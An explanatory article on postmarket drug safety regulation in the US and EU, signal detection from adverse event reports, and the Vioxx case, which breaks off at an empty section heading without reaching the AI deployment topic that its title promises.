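# Postmarket drug safety revisions: from label warnings to market withdrawal, and what they suggest for AI deployment limits

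## How medicines are approved, monitored and restricted

Postmarket drug safety means finding and limiting the harms of medicines after they go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it, and the agency monitors it afterwards. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines, the European Commission authorises some of them for the whole Union, and national regulators authorise others for their own countries.

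The FDA judges new drugs on limited evidence. US manufacturers have had to demonstrate a new drug's safety since 1938 and its effectiveness since 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) explains that the FDA still cannot assert that any drug is completely safe. The agency uses the information available to decide whether a drug is safe enough for the kinds of patients and diseases in which the company tested it.

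### What trials before approval can miss

Trials can fail to reveal a drug's harms for different reasons, depending on how common those harms are. A rare harm may not occur until a very large number of people have taken the drug. A common one, such as a heart attack, may occur during the trials without anyone connecting it to the drug, because people who don't take the drug have heart attacks too.

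Suppose 5,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none develops liver failure. If each patient's true risk is p, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for p gives the largest risk still consistent with the trials. It is very close to 3/5,000, or 0.06%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave it as 3/n for any series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications.

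If two million people went on to take the drug, a risk of 3 in 5,000 would mean 1,200 cases of liver failure, even though the trials had recorded none. This figure is an upper limit, and the best single estimate from the trials is still zero. A University of York teaching note uses a more cautious probability of 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises the limit to about 3.7 in 5,000. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule as meaning that after no events in one group of patients, three events in the next group of the same size would be quite possible.

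For the common harm the difficulty is telling a real increase from chance. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug doubles this to 2%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the drug has no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the increase when it is real (the power). The values of the normal distribution that correspond to those choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

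(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

Such a trial would have, on average, about 23 heart attacks in the comparator group (patients taking a placebo or another medicine) and 46 in the drug group. It would still miss the doubling one time in five. If the harm is ten times rarer, rising from 0.1% to 0.2%, each group needs about 23,500 patients.

A trial's length matters as much as its size. If the 1% and 2% are yearly risks and the trial lasts only three months, each group will have about a quarter as many heart attacks, and the number of people needed in each group rises from 2,300 to roughly 9,400. A trial that ends before a slow harm begins will miss it, however many people take part. A safety database of several thousand people, spread over different doses, comparators and mostly short trials, can therefore be weak evidence on an outcome such as heart attack.

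Evidence about a medicine grows after launch. Doctors, patients and companies submit spontaneous reports of harm seen in someone who took the medicine. Companies run further trials, and researchers study records of routine care. Any of these may produce a signal, which is evidence that suggests a harm strongly enough to justify investigation but does not yet prove it.

### The range of responses

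Regulators can respond to a harm with anything from a line on the label to the end of sales. The table lists the main steps in rough order of severity.

| Response | Effect | Who can impose it in the US | Who can impose it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed side effect | Adds the harm to the label's list of known reactions | The maker, subject to FDA review; the FDA by order since 2007 | The maker, with regulators' approval; regulators after a safety review |
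| Warning | Tells prescribers of a serious risk and how to reduce it | As above | As above |
| Contraindication | Names patients who must not take the drug | As above | As above, with an urgent review if needed |
| Boxed warning | Puts the gravest risks in a box at the start of the label | The FDA | No exact counterpart; the risk usually appears as a warning or contraindication |
| Restricted-use programme | Sets binding conditions on prescribing, dispensing or receiving the drug | The FDA, with statutory enforcement since 2007 | The Commission or national regulators, as conditions of authorisation |
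| Suspension | Halts the approval while the question remains open | The Secretary of Health and Human Services, for an imminent hazard | A member state on its own territory; the Commission across the Union |
| Withdrawal | Ends sales | The maker by choice; the FDA by revoking approval | The maker by choice; the Commission or national regulators by revoking authorisation |

The order is only approximate. A contraindication that covers half of a drug's users restricts it more than a boxed warning that doctors may consider and override. Regulators can also skip steps.

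### What the FDA could order before and after 2007

Until 2007, the FDA had strong powers to refuse or revoke a drug's approval, but weak powers to impose lesser measures once the drug was on sale. It could require a study as a condition of approval, but the Congressional Research Service explains that it could not require a new one after the drug went on sale. It also could not use civil fines to enforce a label change. It could only revoke the approval or threaten to. Revocation was sometimes mandatory, as the Department of Justice noted in a brief to the Supreme Court, because the law says the FDA "shall" withdraw approval of a drug that it finds unsafe under the conditions on its label. But revocation takes a drug away from everyone, including patients for whom it works well, so it was poorly suited to getting stronger wording on a label, and in practice the FDA negotiated.

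Manufacturers generally needed the FDA's agreement before changing a label, but one regulation let them add or strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. The Supreme Court relied on that rule in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009, text on FindLaw). Wyeth made Phenergan, an injectable anti-nausea drug that causes gangrene if it enters an artery. The company learned of a first amputation in 1967 and told the FDA. In 1987 the agency suggested different warnings about arterial exposure, and in 1988 Wyeth submitted a label that included them. The FDA did not reply, and in 1996 it instructed Wyeth to keep the existing wording on this risk. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after an injection in 2000, by which time there had been at least 20 similar amputations. The Court held that the FDA's approval of the label did not shield Wyeth from her claim, because a manufacturer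 is responsible for its label at all times and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning on its own.

In the Phenergan case, the company had the power to act on the drug's dangers but did not use it, and the FDA did not respond to a proposed stronger label for eight years. This complicates the usual account, in which the FDA saw dangers but lacked the power to act.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on 27 September 2007, expanded the FDA's options short of withdrawing a drug. The agency may now require a label change when new safety information emerges. FDA guidance gives the maker 30 calendar days to submit the change or a rebuttal, and the agency can shorten the timetable if necessary to protect public health. Congress extended this power in 2018 to cover reduced effectiveness as well as injuries, and a draft revision of the FDA guidance, issued in September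 2025, incorporates that change. The 2007 Act left makers responsible for their own labels, and Congress declined to adopt a Senate provision that would have required the FDA to approve every label change in advance.

The 2007 law also lets the FDA require studies of a drug already on sale, but the agency must first determine that existing reports and surveillance would not be adequate to assess the risk. To require a clinical trial, which is slower and more expensive, it must also determine that a study short of a trial would not be enough. Each requirement comes with a timetable and periodic reports.

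Restricted-use programmes gained a firm legal basis at the same time, under the name Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). A REMS may be only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. Stronger forms can require special training for prescribers, certification of pharmacies, laboratory results before each supply, or enrolment of every patient in a registry. The maker must assess the programme at 18 months, at three years and in the seventh year, and the FDA must minimise the burden on patients' access. Most of these elements were already part of FDA practice, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency's new powers were to review them on a schedule, settle disputes and punish non-compliance.

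A drug maker that breaches the new requirements can be fined up to $250,000 for a single violation, and up to $10 million in one proceeding if violations continue. It is also banned from selling the drug while in breach, which is probably a heavier penalty than the fines if the drug has large sales.

Congress also funded monitoring. Companies had paid the FDA fees since 1992, but at first the agency could spend them only on reviewing new drugs. Review times fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months in 1994, but many observers saw an imbalance between funding for approving drugs and funding for monitoring them. The 2007 law added $225 million in fees for drug safety over five years. It also required the FDA to screen its database of reported harms every week and to develop a surveillance system based on electronic health data. The National Academies' *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying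 the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) describes that system, required studies and REMS as integral to overseeing a drug throughout its life.

### How the EU decides

The EU runs safety reviews through referrals, in which regulators ask the EMA for a scientific assessment on behalf of the whole Union. EMA's *Referral procedures* distinguishes them by urgency and type of authorisation. Article 107i of the 2001 medicines directive covers urgent safety cases, and Article 31 of the same directive covers less urgent concerns that affect the Union's interests. Article 20 of a separate regulation covers medicines that the Commission has authorised centrally.

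A member state or the Commission starts the urgent procedure when it is considering suspending or revoking a medicine's authorisation or banning its supply, or when it sees an urgent need for a new contraindication, a lower dose or narrower uses. A company cannot start the procedure itself, but if it tells regulators that it is withdrawing a medicine for safety reasons, that notice triggers the procedure. A voluntary withdrawal from one market can therefore lead to a review of every similar product in the Union.

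Under the urgent procedure, as described in EMA's *Questions and answers*, a member state that cannot wait may suspend the medicine on its own territory at once, but must inform the others by the next working day. EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), publishes its questions and gives companies, doctors and the public up to 20 days to send in data. It then has at most 60 days to recommend no action, further study, measures to reduce the risk, changed terms of use, suspension or revocation.

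The recommendation then goes to another committee, which has up to 30 days to consider it. If the review includes any centrally authorised medicine, it goes to the EMA's main committee on human medicines, and the Commission then issues a binding decision. If all the medicines have national authorisations, it goes to a group of national regulators. Member states carry out the group's position directly if it is unanimous; otherwise, the Commission decides.

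These stages can take up to about four months from the committee's first discussion, not counting translation and the Commission's decision. PRAC can shorten its part in an emergency, and EMA guidance allows temporary measures while the assessment continues. The legal basis will soon change. *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, reports that a new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026, with most provisions applying from December 2028.

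### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which the US company Merck sold as Vioxx, was sold in the US only under the older American rules. It was a prescription painkiller for arthritis, acute pain in adults and painful periods. Like ibuprofen and naproxen, it was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and its selling point was that it should do less damage to the stomach.

Cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make several hormone-like substances, has two main forms. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022) traces the hypothesis that COX-1 works continuously to protect the stomach lining and regulate platelets, the blood cells that form clots, while COX-2 appears mainly during inflammation. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain but can also cause ulcers and bleeding. The reasoning was that a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain without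 harming the stomach.

The same selectivity could, in theory, promote clots. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump together. Blood vessels make prostacyclin, which discourages clumping, largely using COX-2. Rofecoxib suppresses prostacyclin, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022). It leaves the thromboxane from platelets largely untouched, so the balance may tip towards clotting, and therefore towards heart attacks and strokes. This mechanism was plausible, but it was not enough to establish whether patients would be harmed, or how many.

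About 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx when the FDA approved it, and their results showed no increase in heart attacks or strokes. The agency had given the application a six-month priority review because of the expected benefit to the stomach. Use then spread quickly. By El-Malah and colleagues' account, sales reached around $400 million in the first year, and in 2000 Merck spent more on advertising Vioxx than any company spent on another drug. The main dates, most of them from FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), are these:

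| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx |
| June 2000 | The FDA receives the results of VIGOR, a trial with fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds but more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen |
| February 2001 | The FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee discusses the trial |
| April 2002 | The new safety information goes onto the label |
| 30 September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide after APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial, shows more heart attacks and strokes |

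The label changed 22 months after the VIGOR results arrived, and Merck withdrew the drug 29 months after that. It did so without input from the FDA, which had not requested a recall and had not yet examined the new data as closely as the company had.

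## Reports from doctors, patients and lawyers

More than 80 million people worldwide took Vioxx, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (2026), a study of UK patient records. Any doctor who suspected that the drug had caused a patient's heart attack could report it to a regulator. Two later studies of such reports differ on how soon heart attacks stood out, and much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers selected and dated the reports.

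### How a report reaches a database

In the United States, reporting is voluntary for the people who see or suffer a harm. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System* lists doctors, pharmacists, nurses, patients, family members and lawyers among those who may report to the agency or the drug's maker. The maker must send the reports it receives to the agency. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) gives the deadline as 15 calendar days if the harm is both serious and unexpected. The 15 days start when the company learns of the harm, so a company can meet the deadline for a heart attack that happened two years earlier.

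The reports go into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which records each harm under a term from MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms. In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

Doctors, patients and companies send reports to their national centre, which reviews them and forwards them to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden for inclusion in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) counted about 42.4 million reports in VigiBase and 26.3 million in FAERS by the end of 2025. After removing duplicates, it found about 11.1 million reports in both databases, more than half of those in FAERS. A signal that appears in both may therefore rest on the same reports.

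By the same count, consumers file 53% of FAERS reports, physicians 25% and lawyers 2.5%. But the lawyers' share can be very large for a drug that is the subject of lawsuits, as the figures below show.

A spontaneous report shows only that someone suspected a drug of causing harm. Neither database records how many people took the drug or for how long, so nobody can use the reports alone to calculate how often a harm occurs. Most harms also go unreported. The UK study cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions never reach a reporting system.

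### How analysts look for a signal

Without data on how many people took a drug, analysts look for disproportionality, which means that a harm makes up a larger share of that drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. They start by sorting every report in the database into four groups.

| | Reports of the harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

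The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares shares, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = ad ÷ bc

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 20 concern liver failure, and 1,000,000 reports about other drugs, of which 2,000 concern liver failure. Liver failure makes up 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.2% of the rest, so the PRR is 10. The ROR is (20 ÷ 980) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 998,000), or about 10.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 15.9. The two ratios are close because liver failure is a small part of both sets of reports. They differ much more when one harm accounts for most of a drug's reports.

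Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the usual thresholds. The PRR should be at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square statistic (a test of whether chance could explain the imbalance) of at least 4. The ROR requires at least three reports and a confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented drug meets both sets of thresholds, which would justify reading the 20 reports closely and checking each patient's history and other medicines. It would not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by ten, because the ratio compares shares of reports, not rates among patients.

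Both formulas are unreliable when there are few reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 terms for harms across four databases, which makes over 200 million possible pairs, and some of them will look alarming by chance. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports of a pair, based on the whole database, and one arrives, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 100. Shrinking the estimate pulls this ratio strongly towards the average for all pairs, but hardly changes a ratio of 100 based on 200 reports where two were expected. EB05 is the lower end of the 90% interval around the shrunken estimate. When it reaches 2, a common threshold, an analyst can be about 95% confident that reports of the pair are arriving at least twice as often as expected.

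EB05 guards against chance but not against bias in who reports what. Under-reporting alone need not distort the ratios. If doctors reported one in ten of all harms, whatever the drug, all four cells would shrink tenfold and the ratios would stay the same. The ROR would also stay the same if doctors reported heart attacks half as often as rashes for every drug, because the factor would cancel. It becomes biased when reporting depends on the combination of drug and harm. For example, doctors may not think to connect heart attacks with a painkiller, or lawyers may advertise for clients who had heart attacks while taking it.

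### Vioxx in VigiBase and in European records

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed when analysts could have detected the link between Vioxx and heart attacks. The researchers applied EB05 to VigiBase quarter by quarter, and a different method to health records covering over 30 million people in Europe.

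VigiBase contained 2,422 reports of acute heart attack in which Vioxx was a suspected cause. The first entered the database in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. EB05 crossed the threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, when it reached 2.94. That quarter began the day after Merck withdrew the drug. EB05 then rose to 48.3 in the third quarter of 2006 and 48.5 in the second quarter of 2008.

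About 93% of the heart attacks (2,260 of 2,422) happened before the withdrawal. The delay in reporting them is more informative than the high percentage, which is expected because few people can keep taking a drug that is no longer sold. Patadia and colleagues concluded that publicity drove the later surge in reports, a clear case of stimulated reporting. They also suggested that lawyers might have encouraged patients and doctors to report old heart attacks, but they did not test this.

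The European records gave a much earlier result. In these records, the researchers compared the heart attack rate while people were taking Vioxx with the rate while they were not. By the third quarter of 2000 the relative risk was 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 6.72), well above the study's threshold of 2. It peaked at 4.8 in the next quarter, fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001 and between 2 and 3 in 2002, and settled at around 2. The figures for 2000 were based on 49 heart attacks and about 5,600 person-years of use.

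Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis did not correct for confounding. People with rheumatic disease are more likely both to take a drug like Vioxx and to have a heart attack, so the records could have shown a raised risk even if the drug were harmless. The decline from 4.8 to about 2 is another reason not to take the earliest figures as the size of the drug's effect. Researchers would also have had to wait six months to a year to use the records, so 2001 is a more realistic date of detection. And the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, whereas a team scanning every drug in 2000 would have had to pick this result out from many false ones.

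Even so, an early warning from the records could have been useful. The FDA already had the VIGOR results, but one explanation for them at the time was that naproxen protected the heart. The European comparison was between people taking Vioxx and people not taking it, whether or not they took naproxen, so naproxen was less likely to explain the difference. Later studies of patient records dealt with confounding more carefully.

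### Why the American reports look different

In *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical off-targets*, Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017) examined the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the harms reported for Vioxx from its launch in 1999. Over the whole study period, heart attacks were reported with Vioxx about 18 times as often as expected. Physicians filed most of the reports until VIGOR was published in November 2000. Between then and the label change of April 2002, physicians' reports held steady while lawyers' reports grew substantially. After the label change, physicians reported slightly less, and lawyers' reports further strengthened the association between Vioxx and cardiovascular harm.

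If heart attacks were prominent from 1999, it is hard to see why VigiBase, which takes in many American reports, would contain none until late 2003. The choice of search terms probably explains much of this. Patadia and colleagues searched VigiBase for "acute myocardial infarction", "silent myocardial infarction" and "ECG signs of myocardial ischemia", but not for the plain term "myocardial infarction", which Maciejewski and colleagues used. A report that mentions a heart attack without further detail would ordinarily go under the plain term, so the narrower search may have missed most of the relevant reports. This omission also weakens the claim that health records were four years faster, because clinical experts had harmonised the definition of a heart attack across the European databases, while the VigiBase search lacked the most obvious term.

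Dates may explain much of the rest. FAERS has identified the type of reporter only since the second quarter of 2002, yet Maciejewski and colleagues describe who filed reports about Vioxx for 1999 and 2000. Their timeline therefore seems to use the date of the harm rather than the date the FDA received the report. If so, a heart attack that happened in 2000 but was reported by a lawyer in 2006 would count under 2000. Heart attacks could then look prominent from the drug's launch even if few people reported them at the time. The delays in VigiBase suggest this effect could be large.

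Neither study establishes how many reports of heart attacks on Vioxx the FDA had received by, say, 2001. To find out, researchers would have to count the reports under the plain term by the date they arrived. Until someone does, the late signal in VigiBase is weak evidence that doctors failed to report heart attacks, and the early prominence in FAERS is weak evidence that the FDA overlooked a signal.

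### How lawsuits inflate a signal

In *Identification of drug-related cardiovascular risks*, Qin, Gan and colleagues (2026) searched reports from 2004 to 2024 in FAERS, the FDA's adverse event database, for drugs linked to cardiovascular harm. Vioxx ranked first among 89 drugs, with 31,196 reports and a reporting odds ratio of 73.4. They took the agreement between this result and the drug's withdrawal as indirect evidence that their method was reliable.

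The odds ratio of 73.4 is much higher than the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for the same reports, which was 10.36. Together the two ratios imply that about 87% of all Vioxx reports in the data concerned a cardiovascular harm, against about 8% of reports on other drugs. When one harm makes up so much of a drug's reports, its odds grow much faster than its share. Neither ratio estimates the risk to patients. Even in the VIGOR trial, 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks against 0.1% on naproxen, a fivefold difference.

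The period the data cover matters more than the choice of formula. The data begin in January 2004, nine months before the withdrawal, so they leave out most of the reports that doctors filed while the drug was on sale and include two decades of reports that followed the publicity and lawsuits. The ROR rises in direct proportion to the number of reports of the harm. If lawsuits had prompted three-quarters of the cardiovascular reports, for example, removing those reports would lower the ROR to about 18. Qin and colleagues do not give a separate figure for lawyers' reports on Vioxx, so how much those reports inflated the ROR is unknown.

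The withdrawal helped to produce these reports, so their agreement with it is poor evidence that the method works. The four statistical tests that Vioxx passed add little support, since all four used the same reports. The narrow confidence interval (71.16 to 75.7) reflects the large number of reports and doesn't account for any bias in how they came to be filed. Qin and colleagues list reporting bias among the study's limitations and say that its signals are not evidence of cause. But they also suggest that the higher ROR among men (78.7, against 71.0 among women) may be due to how the drug acts in the body. Differences in who sued could produce the same gap, and Cutroneo and colleagues warn against using reports to compare risks in this way.

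One way to test for the influence of lawsuits is to repeat the analysis using only health professionals' reports. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the subject of American lawsuits over bone and kidney damage. For osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue) outside the jaw, the ROR fell from 157.9 to 6.33. Lawyers had reported 84.5% of the cases. Canadian reports gave an ROR of 6.24 and Japanese reports 10.5, both close to the health professionals' figure. The drug was still disproportionately reported with osteonecrosis, but the lawsuits had made the disproportionality look about 25 times larger. Removing only the reports coded as coming from lawyers would not fully correct for this, because reports that law firms solicit can also arrive through patients or manufacturers.

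*Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* (2026) describes a similar pattern for docetaxel, a cancer drug whose makers face lawsuits over permanent hair loss. The reporting odds ratio was exceptionally high when the analysis included all reports and much lower when it included only those from health professionals.

Stimulated reporting can also spread to similar drugs. Celecoxib, which Pfizer sells as Celebrex, blocks the same enzyme as Vioxx. Maciejewski and colleagues found that heart attacks and strokes dominated celecoxib's FAERS reports until December 2004, and that lawyers and unidentified people had submitted most of them. Excluding the 8% of reports in which the patient had also taken Vioxx made almost no difference. After Vioxx was withdrawn, the share of celecoxib reports that concerned these harms returned to the background level. An analyst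 who saw only the totals might have taken them for independent evidence that the whole drug class was dangerous.

### Why liver failure is easier to detect than a heart attack

The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the United States in April 2004 with a label that didn't mention severe liver injury. Hashiguchi and colleagues found that reports of this harm crossed the thresholds 18 to 23 months later, depending on the formula, at about the time the FDA issued a public advisory in January 2006. By early 2007, only 28 of the roughly 3.5 million reports in the database were of severe liver injury with telithromycin.

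So few reports can be enough because sudden liver failure is rare. In the invented example above, the new drug had 20 reports of liver failure among its 1,000 reports, 18 more than the two analysts would expect. Suppose the 18 extra reports were of heart attacks instead, and heart attacks made up 3% of reports on other drugs. The new drug would then have 48 reports of heart attacks where analysts expected 30. The PRR would be 1.6, below the threshold of 2. The ROR would still pass its looser test, with a confidence interval starting at about 1.2, but such a small proportional increase could easily come from the age and health of the people taking the drug.

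Doctors are also unlikely to report both harms equally readily, though the example assumes they would. If a patient's liver suddenly fails without an obvious cause, the doctor will probably ask about the patient's medicines, but if an older patient with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor already has several explanations. Patadia and colleagues, discussing Vioxx, point out that doctors may not suspect a drug when the disease it treats is a risk factor for the harm. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, spontaneous reports are the best source for rare, serious harms that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A harm to the heart can therefore be easy to detect if it is distinctive enough.

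Even for distinctive harms, doctors report sooner when they know what to look for. Hashiguchi and colleagues compared three harms that were on a drug's label at launch with three that were not. Signals appeared within 2 to 10 months for the listed harms and after 18 to 44 months for the unlisted ones. For telithromycin, the median delay between a liver injury and the report to the FDA fell from about 328 days before the advisory to 16 days after it. If every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the injury, the signal would have appeared 9 to 11 months after launch, roughly a year sooner. These delays may not be typical, because the study covered only six drugs and the researchers chose harms that had attracted wide media coverage.

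Faster reporting would have helped less with Vioxx. A doctor treating a heart attack usually cannot tell from the patient whether a painkiller contributed to it. Even if doctors had reported every heart attack among Vioxx users within days, the FDA would still have needed to know how many to expect among similar people not taking the drug.

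## The randomised trials of Vioxx

A randomised trial assigns people to the drug or a comparison group by chance, so the comparison group shows how many heart attacks to expect among similar people not taking the drug. Two large trials provided that comparison for Vioxx, although heart attacks were not the main outcome of either. VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), which finished in March 2000, tested whether Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older painkiller. APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), which ended in September 2004, tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel.

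### VIGOR and the stomach

Merck ran the VIGOR trial because it wanted to remove the stomach warning that Vioxx shared with other NSAIDs. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes the trial, which enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centres in 22 countries. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx once a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. The other half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day, a standard dose. There was no placebo group. The median follow-up was nine months and the longest was 13. The trial excluded people who needed aspirin and anyone who had had a heart attack in the past year or a stroke in the past two years.

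The main outcome was a perforation, obstruction, bleed or painful ulcer in the stomach or upper bowel, confirmed by a committee that did not know which drug the patient was taking. It occurred in 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen. The rates were 2.1 and 4.5 per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for a year), a relative risk of 0.5 (confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The counts for the more dangerous events, such as perforations and severe bleeds, were 16 and 37. By the trial's estimate, 41 patients would have to take Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year to prevent one stomach event of any kind.

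In *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, the FDA's statistician, Qian Li, found this difference very robust but questioned how far it extended. Naproxen might not represent all the older NSAIDs, and no one had shown that it was the gentlest of them. The benefit was also less certain among patients who were not taking steroids when the trial began (24 events on Vioxx against 35 on naproxen, relative risk 0.68, confidence interval 0.41 to 1.15). However, more patients left the naproxen group than the Vioxx group because of digestive complaints (9.2% against 6.6%). If some of those complaints were early signs of an ulcer, the trial understated naproxen's harm and therefore Vioxx's advantage.

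### The heart attacks in VIGOR

The published paper gave heart attacks only as percentages, 0.4% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen. It presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. Five years later, three editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, gave the number of heart attacks in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). They reported both the paper's count and a count that added three heart attacks the paper had left out, all in patients taking Vioxx. The last column of the table is based on their figures.

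| Count | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Excess risk per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17 in 2,315 patient-years | 4 in 2,316 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 5.6 |
| With the three omitted | 20 in 2,698 patient-years | 4 in 2,699 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 5.9 |

On the fuller count, there was about one additional heart attack for every 170 patients who took Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year. The relative risk of 5 is very uncertain because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks. Two more in that group would have lowered it to about 3.3.

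Heart attacks were only part of the difference. *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), Merck's briefing for the agency's outside advisers, gives the rates of all confirmed serious clotting events, including strokes, as 1.67 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. Per 1,000 patient-years, patients on Vioxx had about 10 more serious clotting events and about 8 fewer of the dangerous stomach events than those on naproxen. Deaths were slightly more common on Vioxx (22 against 15), but the rate of death from cardiovascular causes was 0.2% in both groups.

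Anyone choosing between Vioxx and a painkiller other than naproxen, or no painkiller at all, needed to know whether Vioxx caused clots or naproxen prevented them. The answer hardly mattered to a patient choosing between Vioxx and naproxen at these doses, because the difference in risk was the same either way.

### The argument that naproxen protected the heart

Merck's explanation was that naproxen had acted like aspirin. The argument needs four premises:

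1. Naproxen, taken twice a day, stops platelets from clumping for the whole interval between doses.
2. Stopping platelets in this way prevents heart attacks.
3. The protection is large enough to account for the difference in VIGOR.
4. Vioxx itself does not raise the risk.

The evidence for the first premise was good. Laboratory studies in people, summarised in Merck's 2001 briefing, found that naproxen had an aspirin-like effect on platelets throughout the dosing interval, while the other NSAIDs tested had weaker or shorter effects. VIGOR patients on naproxen also had more bruises and nosebleeds than those on Vioxx, as one would expect if their blood was clotting less readily.

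The second premise was extrapolated from aspirin, which does prevent heart attacks. In 2000 no trial had shown that naproxen did, or by how much. Aspirin also disables a platelet for the rest of its life, whereas naproxen's effect wears off if the patient misses doses.

The third premise was the weakest. VIGOR compared Vioxx only with naproxen, and the heart attack rate was five times as high on Vioxx on the full count. If Vioxx did not affect heart attack risk, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third of them in people at high risk. If naproxen also prevented a third, Vioxx raised the risk to about 3.3 times what it would have been on placebo. If naproxen had no effect, Vioxx raised it fivefold. VIGOR's data fit all three possibilities equally well, because the trial had no placebo group against which to measure each drug's effect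 separately.

Allowing for chance, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.68, the bottom of the confidence interval, and naproxen would then have needed to prevent only 40% of heart attacks to explain the difference. On the published count, which omitted three heart attacks, the bottom of the interval was 1.39, which requires only 28%, about what aspirin achieves. An aspirin-sized effect was therefore just compatible with the published data, but once the three heart attacks were included, naproxen had to be better than aspirin even at the bottom of the interval.

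To support the fourth premise, Merck pointed to trials that had compared Vioxx with placebo or with NSAIDs other than naproxen. Eight of these, in 5,435 patients with osteoarthritis, showed no significant difference in clotting events. Neither did interim results from two trials in Alzheimer's disease or an analysis that combined the company's trials. This was evidence against a large effect at ordinary doses, but the average dose in the osteoarthritis trials was about 25 mg, half of VIGOR's. According to The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, the FDA's medical reviewers of the original application had already said that the osteoarthritis trials had too few events, at too many different doses and lengths of treatment, to reach meaningful conclusions, and had outlined a need for further studies.

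The biology did not favour naproxen's protection over harm from Vioxx either. Merck acknowledged in its 2001 briefing that a selective COX-2 inhibitor might in theory promote clots, but concluded that the evidence as a whole pointed to naproxen. A fair reading in early 2001 would have been that naproxen probably explained some of the gap but was unlikely to explain all of it. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, the report of APPROVe, similarly wrote that VIGOR's result could reflect harm from high-dose Vioxx, protection by naproxen, chance or some mixture. They added that a more recent pooled analysis made protection by naproxen unlikely to explain the whole result.

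### The three omitted heart attacks

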